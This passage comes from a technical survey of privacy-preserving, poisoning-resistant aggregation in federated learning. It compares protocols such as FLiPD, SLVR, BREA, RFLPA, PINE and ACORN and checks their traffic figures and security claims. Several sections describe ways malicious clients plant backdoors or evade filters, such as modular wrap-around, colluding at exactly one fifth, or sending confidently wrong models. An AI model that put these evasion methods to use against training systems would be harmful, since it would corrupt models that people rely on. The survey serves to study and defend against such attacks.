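In the five-client example, S is 1.42. If the clustering rejects only the attacker, the clipped average is (0.99, 0.99) before noise. If the clustering misses the attacker, clipping shortens the attacker's update from (−9, −9) to about (−1.0, −1.0), and the average is (0.59, 0.59), which still points in the right direction.

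Nguyen and colleagues choose λ with a formula from differential privacy, but the noise gives almost no privacy. Their privacy parameter ε is between 395 and 4,191, depending on the task, while meaningful guarantees usually need a single-digit ε. The noise is meant to drown out what remains of a backdoor. They prove this works for linear models and rely on experiments for neural networks. In one experiment, 40 of 100 clients tried to plant a backdoor in a detector of malicious network traffic. Noise alone did not remove the backdoor until the noise's standard deviation reached 0.10, which reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs to 54.2%. After clustering and clipping, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

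Another experiment shows why the filter needs all three steps. Attackers made up 80 of the 200 clients, and each trained on a different share of poisoned data, from 5% to 20%, so that no gap separated their models from the honest ones. The clustering caught none of them. The backdoor worked every time with clustering alone, but never when clipping and noise were added.

Nguyen and colleagues run this filter between two non-colluding servers, using the ABY framework, to keep the updates private. The table lists the operations involved.

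| Step | Work on shares | Size of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distances | inner products, then square roots and divisions | d multiplications for each pair and each client |
| Clustering | comparisons of distances | about n²/2 distances |
| Clipping bound | a median of the lengths | n lengths |
| Clipping and averaging | each update times a hidden factor | d multiplications per client |

Only the inner products and the clipping take more work as the model grows. The other steps handle a few thousand numbers, even for 100 clients. But HDBSCAN has to build a minimum spanning tree (the shortest set of links that connects all the points), which is very slow under MPC. Nguyen and colleagues replace it with DBSCAN, a simpler algorithm that treats two clients as neighbours if their distance is below one fixed radius, and they find the radius by binary search. The substitution did little harm,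 and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the private version rejected every poisoned model while the original let a few through. A server can add the noise without MPC, after opening the average. With the largest model and 100 clients, a private training round took about six hours.

### Shrinking the upload to its ordinary size

One of a client's two shares need not travel in full. In Chandran, Önen and Schneider (2026), *FLiPD*, client i draws a random 128-bit seed and sends it to server 1. Server 2 receives

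gᵢ ⊕ PRG(seedᵢ),

where PRG is a pseudorandom generator and ⊕ is XOR. Server 1 expands the seed to full length itself. The client uploads 128 bits more than it would without protection. For 100,000 parameters of 32 bits this is 0.40 MB, compared with 0.80 MB for *FLOD*, an earlier two-server protocol. Chandran and colleagues put the figure above 50 MB for Prio and Elsa, two protocols whose clients also supply material for validating their inputs. On the way back, the servers share the result in the same way, so each client downloads one seed and one vector, and neither server sees the new global update.

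XOR shares suit a filter based on the Hamming distance, which is the number of bit positions in which two updates differ. Each server XORs its shares of two updates without any communication, which produces a shared vector with a 1 wherever the updates differ. The servers then convert these bits to additive shares, which accounts for most of the traffic, and add them up. They total each client's distances to all the others, reject the client if its total lies more than two standard deviations from the mean, and keep these decisions hidden. FLOD also uses Hamming distances, but measures them from a base model that the server has to supply.

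The two-standard-deviation rule can fail when a fifth of the clients collude, because at most a fifth of any set of numbers can lie two or more standard deviations above the mean. If the colluding clients all have the same total distance, however large, they sit at most two standard deviations above the mean, and the rule accepts them all. Chandran and colleagues tested the filter with exactly 20% malicious clients, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on motion-sensor data from phones, under four attacks each. Unfiltered plain averaging was more accurate than FLiPD in six of the eight cases. When the attackers swapped labels on MNIST, FLiPD reached 68.8% accuracy, plain averaging 77.2% and FLTrust 84.4%. Part of the loss comes from the protection itself, since FLiPD was also less accurate than plain averaging when nobody attacked, by 1.1 points on MNIST and 6.6 on the sensor data.

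FLiPD also adds noise, this time to stop outsiders and clients from learning about individuals from the global model. Each server draws its own Laplace noise, splits it into shares and adds it to the shared sum. A server that colludes with clients can subtract its own noise but not the other server's. For their protocol without a filter, He et al. suggest having one client add n times the required noise to its own update before sharing it. This is weaker because that client knows the noise and can pass it on, and a filter might well reject such a noisy update.

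The argument for how much noise FLiPD adds is doubtful. The noise has to match the largest difference that one client can make. Chandran and colleagues set this difference to four standard deviations of the total distances, because the filter accepts only totals within a band of that width. But two updates can have equal totals and still be far apart. If half of the clients send only zeros and half send only ones, all totals are equal and the standard deviation is zero. Every client then passes and the servers add no noise, although the two groups differ in every bit. A norm bound on each update would be a sounder basis for the noise.

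The traffic between the servers is also less certain than the client's. Chandran and colleagues calculated 7.00 GB for 100 clients with 100,000 parameters each, of which 2.55 GB falls in the online phase. They describe this figure as the traffic per round in one place and per client in another, and the second fits the arithmetic better. The filter accounts for 2.54 GB of the online traffic. One client's 99 comparisons cover 317 million bits, and 2.54 GB is 8 bytes per bit, which is what two servers send if each sends one 32-bit number. If the figure is per client, a full round, with 50 times as many pairs of clients, would take about 350 GB. The reported 11% saving over Prio+, a successor to Prio that does not compare clients with each other, would then be comparing a per-client figure with a total. Chandran and colleagues also point to ScionFL, which has the same client upload and an eighth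 of the server traffic but needs three servers, two of them honest.

### Testing updates on other clients' data

Distances and angles are only indirect evidence that an update is harmful. A server could instead test whether the update improves the model on clean examples, but these must resemble the clients' data, and in federated learning only the clients have such data. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) uses MPC to run this test on data from the clients. Each client secret-shares its update and a small random sample of its training data, Dⱼ, among a group of servers, most of which must be honest.

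For each client i, the servers randomly draw a check committee of 2f + 1 clients, where f is the number of malicious clients. The committee members do no work. The servers only use their data, on which they compute the scores

sᵢⱼ = accuracy(w + gᵢ, Dⱼ) − accuracy(w, Dⱼ).

If the current model classifies 6 of client j's 10 examples correctly and the model with client i's update classifies 7 correctly, client i's score on those examples is 0.1. The servers sort client i's scores, drop the f/2 highest and the f/2 lowest, and average the rest. They keep the clients with the highest averages, for example 90% of clients if 10% are malicious. They also reject any update longer than a fixed multiple of the median length, because accuracy is an unreliable signal early in training. The servers reveal only the final average of the remaining updates, so the scores and decisions stay hidden.

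Malicious clients can now cheat in two ways, through their updates and through their validation data. The trimming does not fully protect against false validation data. With f = 10, a committee has 21 members, and if all 10 malicious clients were on it, dropping 5 scores at each end could leave 5 false ones among the remaining 11. Random selection makes this unlikely. When 10 of 100 clients are malicious, a committee contains more than 5 of them about once in 190 draws.

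Choi and colleagues' test of the filter favored the attacker by letting a malicious committee member directly assign the highest possible score to accomplices and the lowest to everyone else. The attackers also tuned their updates to pass the check. The table gives the accuracy after 500 training rounds with 10 malicious clients out of 100. The last column gives the best result among four simpler checks, each tested against an attack tuned to it.

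| Dataset | SLVR | Best simpler check |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 83.0% | 79.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 83.6% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 73.3% | 29.1% |

Against cruder attacks, such as swapped labels, the checks mostly performed about equally well. The simpler checks were two norm bounds, a bound on the distance from a reference update and a threshold on cosine similarity. Choi and colleagues did not test Krum or FLAME, so the large gap on the harder datasets shows an advantage only over the simpler checks.

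Testing on current client data also helps when the data change. In one experiment, 20 of 100 clients switched from MNIST to SVHN at regular intervals. Updates trained on SVHN's house-number images had much larger norms, so the norm bounds rejected them all and the model never learned the new data. SLVR adapted, but Choi and colleagues had switched off its own norm bound for this experiment, and that bound was part of the version they describe as the most robust.

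The table shows the traffic and time measured with three semi-honest servers under replicated sharing, simulated on one laptop. The model is ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters. Each client has 10 validation examples, and the servers communicate over a simulated long-distance network (200 Mbit/s, 20 ms delay). A tenth of the clients are malicious, so the committees have 3 members for 10 clients and 5 for 20.

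| Step | 10 clients | 20 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | 4.8 GB, 7 min | 9.6 GB, 14 min |
| Accuracy on committee data | 2.0 GB, 35 min | 2.2 GB, 58 min |
| Choosing the best clients | under 1 MB, 23 s | under 1 MB, 24 s |

The norm bound uses about 43 bytes of traffic per parameter and client, more than the accuracy test. This is close to the 48 bytes that three servers would send if each passed on one 128-bit number per parameter. The squared length of an update is its inner product with itself, and each server needs to send only one number in total to compute an inner product, so a better implementation could probably avoid most of this traffic.

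The accuracy test is the main obstacle. Its time grows in proportion to committee size, at about 695 seconds per member in both columns, while its traffic hardly grows even though the number of clients doubles. Both patterns suggest that the figures cover a test of a single client's model. If so, testing all 20 clients one after another would take 19 hours. The robustness experiments had 100 clients and would have needed committees of 21, so one training round would take 2,100 tests and about 17 days. Choi and colleagues point out that the tests can run in parallel on more machines, but acknowledge that more clients and larger models remain computationally demanding.

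A variant halves the time by replacing accuracy with the model's average confidence in its top prediction, which requires running only the updated model. In the attack experiments, it scored within about two points of the accuracy version. But confidence does not depend on the correct labels, so an attacker could try to pass the filter with a model that is confidently wrong. The attack in the experiments did not exploit this because it selected poisoned models by accuracy.

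## Second position: one server, with the clients doing the computation

Filtering with several servers requires a second organisation, and clients cannot check that the two never pool their shares. A keyboard maker, for example, already has a server and millions of phones, so it could skip the second organisation and give the shares to the phones. Güler and Avestimehr (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning*, point out that federated learning has only one server. Mai, Yan and Pang (2024), in *RFLPA*, consider any reliance on two non-colluding parties vulnerable in real life.

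With the shares spread over 100 clients, an attacker may need more than 30 colluders, rather than two, to reconstruct an update. The clients also don't need Beaver triples, because parties with an honest majority can multiply Shamir shares locally. However, they have to stay online, exchange shares with one another and compute the filter.

### Distances computed on shares

BREA, a protocol by So and colleagues, runs Multi-Krum. Each client splits its update into Shamir shares using random polynomials of degree t. Every client then holds one share of every update. For each pair of updates, each client subtracts one share from the other, squares the difference for each of the d parameters, and sends the server the sum of the squares.

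Suppose client A's update is the single number 10 and client B's is 7, and their secret-sharing polynomials are 10 + 3z and 7 + 5z. The difference is 3 − 2z, so clients 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 1, −1 and −3. They square these shares and send the server 1, 1 and 9, which lie on (3 − 2z)² = 9 − 12z + 4z². The server computes the value at zero as 3 · 1 − 3 · 1 + 9 = 9, which is (10 − 7)². Squaring doubles the degree from 1 to 2, so the server needs three numbers instead of two.

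The server runs Multi-Krum on the distances in the clear and announces the m clients it selected. Each client adds up its shares of the selected updates and sends the sum to the server, which recovers the aggregate from the clients' sums.

Malicious clients can send false numbers in either step. The server corrects them with Reed-Solomon decoding, which also repairs scratched CDs. Suppose clients 4 and 5 send 25 and 49, and client 2 lies and sends 50 instead of 1. Two different polynomials of degree 2 share at most two points, so only the true one passes through four of the five points, and the server can discard the 50. In general, the server can recover a polynomial of degree t from n clients, of whom S send nothing and E send false numbers, if

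S + 2E + t + 1 ≤ n.

A false number does twice as much damage as a missing one because the server doesn't know which one it is. For squared distances, 2t takes the place of t. Adding Multi-Krum's own requirement, So and colleagues arrive at

n ≥ 2f + 1 + max(m + 2, S + 2t)

for f malicious clients. In their main experiment, 12 of 40 clients sent random vectors, with t = 7 and m = 13. BREA learned to classify handwritten digits about as well as plain averaging did without attackers. But these settings leave room for only one dropout.

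### Checking the shares

A malicious client could also hand out shares that do not lie on one polynomial of degree t. Verifiable secret sharing prevents this by making the client publicly commit to its polynomial. BREA uses Paul Feldman's scheme. For the polynomial 42 + 17z from the earlier Shamir example, the client publishes ψ⁴² and ψ¹⁷, where ψ is a public number and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Party 2 holds the share 76 and checks that ψ⁷⁶ = ψ⁴² · (ψ¹⁷)². Computing 17 from ψ¹⁷ requires finding a discrete logarithm, which is infeasible in a large enough group.

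However, Feldman's scheme hides a value only if it is hard to guess. A rounded parameter has perhaps a few thousand plausible values, so anyone can raise ψ to each of them and compare the results with the published commitment. BREA as specified therefore exposes the updates. Torben Pedersen's variant avoids this by multiplying each commitment by a random power of another number.

The check also places no limit on the size of a parameter. So and colleagues scaled parameters by 1,024 and used the modulus 2³² − 5. Suppose a malicious client sets a parameter that honest clients leave at zero to 65,536, which represents a change of 64. This should add 65,536² = 2³² to its squared distance from each honest update, but modulo 2³² − 5 it adds only 5. If the rest of the update looks honest, Multi-Krum accepts it. An attacker can defeat a larger modulus by entering a larger number, so the protocol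 needs a separate bound on each parameter.

### Packing several parameters into one polynomial

In BREA each client sends every other client a share as long as the update, so it uploads about n · d numbers. Packed secret sharing reduces this by hiding ℓ parameters as the values of one polynomial at ℓ agreed points. For example, 3z² + 8z + 11 hides the parameters 6 and 7 as its values at −1 and −2. Clients 1, 2 and 3 receive its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 22, 39 and 62. Each client holds one number instead of two, and three clients together can recover both parameters.

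Packing weakens privacy because a polynomial of degree t protects one secret against t colluding clients, but protects ℓ secrets against only t − ℓ + 1. In the example, t is 2, so a single client learns nothing, but two clients together learn something about the pair. A large ℓ therefore requires a large t, which requires many clients. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes a design that cannot use packing because only a few aggregators hold the shares.

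### The four communication rounds of RFLPA

Mai and colleagues combine packing with FLTrust. The server trains on 200 clean examples to get the reference update g₀, and gives each client packed shares of g₀ along with its length. One training round then takes four communication rounds.

1. **Sharing the updates.** Each client rescales its update to the length of g₀ and rounds towards zero, so that rounding cannot make it longer. It packs the parameters into polynomials and sends every other client one share of each. The server forwards these messages, so the client encrypts them and signs them with a key from a trusted issuer.
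2. **Re-sharing the dot products.** Each client checks the shares it has received. For every client j, it multiplies its shares of gⱼ by its shares of g₀, and also by themselves, and adds up the products. It now holds shares of partial sums of ⟨gⱼ, g₀⟩ and ‖gⱼ‖², and it splits these shares among all clients again.
3. **Sending the final shares.** Each client combines the pieces into shares of the complete sums and sends them to the server. The server decodes them, checks that no update is longer than g₀, computes the trust scores and broadcasts them.
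4. **Sending the aggregate.** Each client multiplies its shares of the updates by the trust scores, adds them up and sends the result. The server decodes the sum and divides by the total trust.

Without the second round, the server would learn more than the total it needs. For example, if the update is (2, −1, 4, 5, 6, 3) and the reference is (1, 2, 0, 3, −2, 1), both packed in pairs, the clients' products would give the server a sum of −10 for the first members of the pairs and 16 for the second members, rather than only the total, 6. Re-sharing in the second round lets the clients add the partial sums before the server receives anything. It also reduces the degree from 2t back to t.

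The table counts the numbers that one client sends, excluding commitments and signatures. The example has 300 clients, 1.6 million parameters and ℓ = 30, with the dot products also packed 30 at a time.

| Round | Numbers sent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n · d/ℓ | 16 million |
| 2 | 2n²/ℓ | 6,000 |
| 3 | 2n/ℓ | 20 |
| 4 | d/ℓ | 53,000 |

With ℓ = n/10, the total is 10d + 20n + 20 + 10d/n. The first term no longer contains n, because each additional client receives a share but also lets everyone pack more parameters into each polynomial. Traffic per client therefore grows in proportion to d + n, compared with d · n for BREA.

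Mai and colleagues also reduce the number of commitments, from t + 1 per parameter in Feldman's scheme to one per polynomial. The client publishes ψ raised to the polynomial's value at a secret point α, and sends a short proof with each share. But the paper describes each client choosing its own α, and anyone who knows α can produce a valid proof for any number, so a malicious client could still hand out inconsistent shares. The check is reliable only if someone other than the client generates α and keeps it secret.

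### Measured traffic and computing time

Mai and colleagues compared the two protocols on a model with 1.6 million parameters. They also ran RFLPA with Krum in place of FLTrust, to separate the effect of packing from that of the filter.

| | BREA | RFLPA | RFLPA with Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic per client, 300 clients | 1,910 MB | 82.5 MB | 79.6 MB |
| Traffic per client, 600 clients | 3,814 MB | 82.5 MB | 89.9 MB |
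| Client computing time, 100 clients | 44.7 min | 3.4 min | 13.6 min |
| Client computing time, 400 clients | 294 min | 42.6 min | 75.8 min |
| Server computing time, 400 clients | 287 min | 26.5 min | 62.8 min |

Almost all of the saving in traffic comes from packing, since the choice of filter hardly affects traffic. Mai and colleagues summarise the saving as over 75%, but it is 96% with 300 clients and 99.3% with 2,000. On a 10 Mbit/s uplink, sending BREA's 1,910 MB takes 25 minutes and sending RFLPA's 82.5 MB takes just over one. Computing time grows much faster than traffic, and each RFLPA client does about 12 times as much work when there are four times as many clients. The computing times were measured on a 16-core server with a graphics card, so phones would probably need longer. Still, three systems based on homomorphic encryption needed between 30 and 156 hours of server time for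 the same task.

The traffic figures are probably too low for a secure version of either protocol. BREA's figure is almost exactly 301 times the size of an update at 4 bytes per parameter, so it cannot include commitments. RFLPA's figure is 13 times the size of that update. The shares from the first round account for ten of the 13, so the figure cannot also include the shares that a client receives, which would add another ten.

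The shares are also too short for the commitments to be secure. In both protocols, the commitments are secure only if discrete logarithms are hard to compute in a group whose size equals the modulus of the shares. With a 32-bit modulus, an attacker can compute a discrete logarithm in roughly 65,000 steps. A secure modulus has about 256 bits, so each share takes 32 bytes instead of 4. An RFLPA client would then upload about 500 MB, and a BREA client with 300 participants about 15 GB. RFLPA still uploads less, but 500 MB is a lot for a phone to send in every training round.

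### Accuracy under attack

In the accuracy tests, the server picked 100 of 10,000 clients in each training round. Some attackers sent random vectors and others swapped the labels in their training data. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs with 10%, 20% and 30% attackers.

| Method | No attackers | Random vectors | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 76% | 14%, 13%, 13% | 72%, 68%, 59% |
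| Trimmed mean | 76% | 57%, 51%, 47% | 71%, 68%, 56% |
| BREA | 70% | 69%, 68%, 68% | 70%, 67%, 65% |
| RFLPA | 74% | 70%, 70%, 69% | 71%, 70%, 69% |

On two easier datasets, handwritten digits and clothing, RFLPA's accuracy fell by at most two points as the share of attackers rose from zero to 30%. Without attackers, RFLPA was slightly less accurate than plain averaging on all three datasets.

Random vectors with entries in the hundreds are easy to filter out, but Mai and colleagues also tried subtler attacks on CIFAR-10. In two backdoor attacks with 30% malicious clients, RFLPA correctly classified 66% and 69% of the images with the attacker's trigger, compared with 28% and 19% for plain averaging. Under an attack designed to defeat Krum, RFLPA's accuracy stayed at 70%. None of these attacks targeted FLTrust.

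### ByzSecAgg

Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire (2023), in *ByzSecAgg*, kept BREA's Multi-Krum filter and found another way to shorten the shares. Each client cuts its update into K pieces and uses them as the first K coefficients of a polynomial, so that a share is only d/K numbers long. Squaring these shares would not give the distance, because it would mix the pieces. Each client therefore shares its update a second time with the pieces in reverse order. If the difference between two updates has the pieces 3 and 1, the two polynomials multiply to

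(3 + z)(1 + 3z) = 3 + 10z + 3z².

The middle coefficient, 10, is 3² + 1², the squared distance. Clients add random polynomials to hide the other coefficients from the server.

Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues used formulas to compare the traffic of ByzSecAgg and BREA, and did not time an implementation. With 1,000 clients, of whom 100 are malicious, 100 collude and 200 may drop out, K can be at most 200. At that value, a model of 21.8 million parameters requires about 220 million numbers per client in ByzSecAgg, compared with 21.8 billion in BREA. Each client also publishes 998 commitments, regardless of the model's size. The security proof requires a modulus of about 256 bits, so the 220 million numbers take up 7 GB, about 80 times the size of the update.

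### When clients drop out between rounds

Phones lose their connection or run out of battery, and this is more likely to happen during a protocol with several communication rounds. In BREA and RFLPA, once a client has sent out shares of its update, the other clients can filter the update and add it to the aggregate even if its owner goes offline. But each client also holds shares of everyone else's updates, and the server can decode only if enough clients stay online.

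Mai and colleagues chose t = 40 and ℓ = 10 for their 100 clients and wanted to tolerate 20 dropouts. Decoding a polynomial of degree 40 takes 41 shares, so the 80 remaining clients would be enough, and the server could also correct 19 false shares. However, the products in the second round have degree 80, and decoding them takes 81 shares, so the 80 remaining clients could not determine the result even if all of them were honest. Choosing t = 39 would fix this while still protecting the updates against 30 colluding clients.

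Even with no dropouts, the condition at degree 80 allows at most nine false shares. The accuracy tests had up to 30 attackers, and Mai and colleagues define a malicious client as one that submits a poisoned update. If ten of the attackers had also sent false dot products, they could have stopped the training round.

Losses add up over the rounds. If a tenth of the remaining phones leave in each round, 90 of 100 clients finish the first and 81 the second. The products require 81, so there are none to spare and a single false share would make the computation fail. After four rounds, 66 are left. The server can start with more clients, but then each client has more work between rounds. With 300 participants, an RFLPA client computes for 24.5 minutes on the test machine, and a phone would have to stay awake and connected for at least that long. A user can easily interrupt it by unlocking the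 phone or leaving home. The server also has to wait in every round until enough slow phones have answered.

Phones usually cannot contact one another directly. BREA assumes they can, which Mai and colleagues call unrealistic, so RFLPA sends every share through the server. With 300 clients and the 4-byte shares used in the measurements, the first round alone takes about 19 GB in each direction. *NFSA* (2026) avoids this forwarding by splitting values into two additive shares and using keys agreed in advance, but it computes sums and does not filter updates.

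*TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) is designed for networks of small sensors, where dropouts are routine because sensors run out of battery, lose their connection and sleep to save power. Each device votes only +1 or −1 on every parameter, which limits the damage that one attacker can do. The devices share their votes within a small cluster, and the cluster's server learns only the majority. After the sharing, a device sends two numbers per parameter, however many devices take part. The limit on dropouts and false shares is the same as for RFLPA's products, S + 2E + 2t + 1 ≤ n. To keep the online phase short, the devices prepare random values before every training round. This preparation takes a chain of secure multiplications about as long as the number of devices in the cluster.

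## Third position: check only that each update is within bounds

Krum compares every pair of client updates, which takes about n²d/2 multiplications on hidden numbers for n clients and updates of length d. Checking a norm bound handles each update separately and takes nd multiplications, about 50 times fewer with 100 clients.

A norm bound also lets the clients do most of the arithmetic. Each client can compute the length of its own update in the clear. It then only has to prove to another party that the length is within the bound, which can take far less traffic than computing the length under MPC. Clients can't do the same for Krum, because whether it accepts an update depends on other updates they cannot see. Honest clients can pass the check by clipping their updates before sending them, because the bound is public.

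If m of n clients are malicious and the bound is M, they can move the mean by at most mM/n. With 10 attackers among 10,000 phones and a bound of 2, that is 0.002 per training round. The bound also rules out the backdoor attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which needs an update scaled up by the number of clients. *ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues) and *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) both cite a study by Shejwalkar and others that found norm bounds sufficient against untargeted poisoning under realistic conditions for large deployments.

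Someone still has to choose the bound. Honest updates shrink as the model converges, so a fixed bound lets attackers send updates that are increasingly larger than honest ones. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) lets clients report the lengths of their updates and sets the bound at 1.5 times the median. Clients don't have to prove that their reports are true, because the median stays in the honest range as long as most of them are. In the paper's experiments, this bound stopped ordinary backdoors from a single attacker per round without slowing training. But the server learns the length of each update.

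### Why a length check needs a limit on each entry

Secret sharing and most proof systems calculate modulo some number q, and the squared length of an update can reach or exceed q. Suppose q is 101 and the longest permitted update has length 3, so its squared length is at most 9. If a malicious client sends (10, 1), the squared length is 100 + 1 = 101, which is 0 modulo 101, and the update passes. The same wrap-around lets a parameter of 65,536 go undetected in BREA's distance computation.

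Limiting each entry to between −3 and 3 fixes this by excluding the 10. The limit doesn't restrict honest clients, since a larger entry would violate the length bound by itself. The squares of two such entries add up to at most 18, so the sum cannot reach 101. In general, d entries of size at most b are safe if d·b² is less than q. For a million 16-bit entries, d·b² is at most about 2⁵², which fits easily into 64-bit arithmetic.

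The extra limit on entries accounts for most of the overhead because it needs a comparison for each of a client's d parameters, while the squared length needs only one comparison per client. The protocols differ mainly in how they avoid the per-parameter comparisons.

### Proofs that two servers check

In Prio, a system by Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh, the client sends each of two or more servers a share of its data and a share of a proof that the data satisfy some public condition. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) explains how such a proof works. For example, a client with the update (2, 3) might want to prove that it squared both numbers correctly.

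1. The client finds the simplest polynomial f with f(1) = 2 and f(2) = 3, which is f(z) = z + 1. These are the first factors of the two multiplications. The second factors define another polynomial g, which is the same here because the client is squaring.
2. It multiplies them to get h(z) = z² + 2z + 1. The values h(1) = 4 and h(2) = 9 are the two squares.
3. It sends the servers shares of the coefficients of h, along with shares of one Beaver triple.

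The servers can compute shares of f and g from their shares of the update, and shares of h(1) + h(2) = 13 from their shares of h, without communicating. To check h, they pick a random point r and use the triple to test whether f(r)·g(r) = h(r). With the correct h, both sides are 36 at r = 5. A client trying to pass off 3² as 1 could send h(z) = z² − 6z + 9, which gives 4 and 1 at z = 1 and z = 2, but 4 instead of 36 at r = 5. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so a client that cannot predict r has almost no chance of passing the test with a false h when q is large. The servers also multiply the difference between the two sides by r, because otherwise the client could hide a constant error in h behind a false triple.

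The servers thus check any number of multiplications with a single multiplication of their own. In a test by Rathee and colleagues with 50 clients and 100,000 parameters, which covered only the limit on the size of entries, each Prio server sent only about 2 KB, but each client sent 59.1 MB for an update that takes 0.4 MB in the clear. The clients sent so much because Prio limits the size of an entry by having the client share each of the entry's bits as a separate number modulo q and prove that each is 0 or 1.

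In *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023), the client shares the entries whole instead of splitting them into bits, and proves that the sum of their squares, modulo q, is within the bound. The true sum is then either within the bound or at least q. Since q is far larger than the bound, a rough test can tell the two cases apart.

The test takes the dot product of the update with a random vector of −1s, 0s and 1s. For the update (10, 1), the absolute value of the result is 9, 10 or 11 unless the 10 is multiplied by 0. For an honest update of two whole numbers with length at most 3, the absolute value never exceeds 4. One random vector can miss a cheater, so the client repeats the test. Reaching an error probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ takes about 1,110 vectors. The client has to prove limits only for these results, however many parameters the model has.

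A client that knew the random vectors in advance could design an update to evade the check. The client therefore uses the standard Fiat–Shamir heuristic, deriving the vectors from a hash of the data it is sending, and the whole proof fits into one message to each server. Rothblum and colleagues calculated how much traffic the proof adds to plain secret sharing with 64-bit numbers.

| Entries | Added by PINE | Added by sharing every bit |
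|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22% | over 1,500% |
| 100,000 | 3.18% | over 1,500% |
| 1 million | 0.49% | over 1,500% |
| 10 million | 0.13% | over 1,500% |

The check enforces the bound exactly, apart from a tiny error probability. An earlier protocol with similarly low traffic could accept updates 50 times longer than the bound.

### Proofs for a single server

EIFFeL keeps Prio's proofs but has only one server, so clients check one another's proofs. Some clients may be malicious, so Roy Chowdhury and colleagues replace additive shares with Shamir shares, which let the server correct false answers by Reed-Solomon decoding. The protocol tolerates m malicious clients of the n clients in total if m is less than about a third of n. After a setup phase, it has four rounds.

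1. Clients publish their keys, and the server publishes the condition that updates must satisfy.
2. Each client sends every other client an encrypted share of its update and its proof.
3. The clients check the shares and publish short summaries of each proof, from which the server works out which updates are valid.
4. The clients add up their shares of the valid updates and send the sums to the server.

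A client that receives a bad share can complain publicly. If more than m clients complain about the same sender, at least one of them is honest, so the server excludes the sender. If m or fewer complain, the sender publishes the disputed shares. This reveals nothing about its update, because at most m shares become public and reconstruction takes m + 1. A few malicious clients therefore cannot stop the training round.

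EIFFeL's traffic is very high. Bell and colleagues cite 94 MB per client for n = 100 clients and d = 10,000 parameters, which take 31 KB in the clear. They estimate that the traffic grows with d·n². EIFFeL also uses Feldman's scheme to make shares checkable, so it seems to expose rounded parameters to guessing, as BREA does.

RoFL adds proofs to secure aggregation with cancelling masks. For an entry w and a mask r, a client sends the commitments g^w·h^r and g^r, where g and h are public numbers. When the server multiplies all clients' commitments, the masks cancel, leaving g raised to the sum of the entries. The server must then solve a discrete logarithm to get the sum, which it can do by search because the sum is small.

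Each client attaches Bulletproofs, a type of short zero-knowledge proof, to show that the entries of its update are within the limit. To bound the update's length, it also commits to the square of every entry and proves that the squares are correct and that their sum is small enough. The proofs need no extra communication rounds. With 262,000 parameters, each client sends 75 MB, 72 times the size of the unencrypted update. The range proofs take up only a kilobyte or two of this. Almost all the rest is commitments and proofs that the client formed them properly, at about 286 bytes per parameter.

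Computing the proofs took 157 seconds on a 16-core machine and 514 seconds on a two-core one. If the server only limits the size of the entries, it can wait for the commitments and then check a random sample, which cut the time on the larger machine from 154 seconds to 9. The shortcut assumes that an effective attack changes at least 0.5% of the entries. It doesn't work for the length bound, because a single unchecked entry can make the sum of squares wrap around. For that bound, Lycklama and colleagues train in a random subspace with fewer parameters. For a model with 273,000 parameters, this cut the traffic from 36 to 5 times that of secure aggregation, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%.

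ACORN removes most of the traffic by using a single 32-byte commitment for the whole update. To prove that an entry x lies between 0 and 7, for example, the client uses 4x(7 − x) + 1, which is positive if x is in the range and negative if it is not. Every positive whole number of this form is a sum of three squares, and no negative number is. For x = 3, the value is 49 = 6² + 3² + 2², while for x = 9 it is −71. The client proves for all entries together that these values are sums of three squares. Since the proof only shows equality modulo q, the client must also show that none of the numbers is large enough to wrap around. A rough test with random projections, much like PINE's, is sufficient because q is larger than 2²⁵⁰.

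With 1,000 clients and 262,000 parameters, a client sends 1,032 KB, compared with 1,030 KB for secure aggregation without checks. Creating the proof still takes a long time. It took 76 seconds on a single laptop core, and Bell and colleagues found that a recent phone was about three times slower.

ACORN must also ensure that the masks cancel. Proving that each client expanded its keys into masks correctly would take too much computation, so the clients jointly prove only that their masks add up to the total the server removes. If this proof fails, the server cannot tell who cheated and aborts, so one malicious client can block every training round it takes part in. A second version, ACORN-robust, lets the server identify and exclude cheaters by having pairs of clients commit to the masks they share. Its number of communication rounds grows with the logarithm of n. Each client sends 1,350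 KB if 5% of clients are malicious and another 5% drop out, but 14 MB if both figures are 33%. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) achieves similar robustness in three rounds.

### Letting the servers compute the length

In ELSA, two servers compute the length of each update under MPC. The clients make this practical by supplying the random values that the computation uses up.

A client writes each entry as w bits and gives each server an XOR share of each bit, a method taken from Prio+. A w-bit number cannot exceed 2ʷ − 1, so the client does not need to prove that its entries are within the limit. The servers reject any update with too many bits. They convert the bits to additive shares, which takes one oblivious transfer per bit, then square every entry and compare the sum of the squares with the bound. Only the result of the comparison becomes public.

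If the servers made their own triples for the squaring, they would need 3,072 bytes per parameter, as in the Krum baseline. ELSA's clients instead choose a random number a for each parameter and send the servers shares of a and a². To square x, the servers open e = x − a and compute x² = a² + 2ex − e². The client can safely know a because it already knows x. With 64-bit numbers, supplying a and a² takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 32 in the larger ring that makes checking them reliable.

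But a malicious client could send a false pair, such as 5 and 24, to make its update seem shorter. The servers therefore use up a second pair to check the first. Suppose the second pair is 8 and 64, and the servers draw the random number t = 3 after receiving both. They open e = 3 · 5 − 8 = 7 and compute

t²·a² − b² − 2t·e·a + e²,

where a and b are the two random numbers. With the correct pair, this is 9 · 25 − 64 − 210 + 49 = 0. With 24 instead of 25 it is −9. The client could hide the error by also changing the 64, but only if it knew t in advance.

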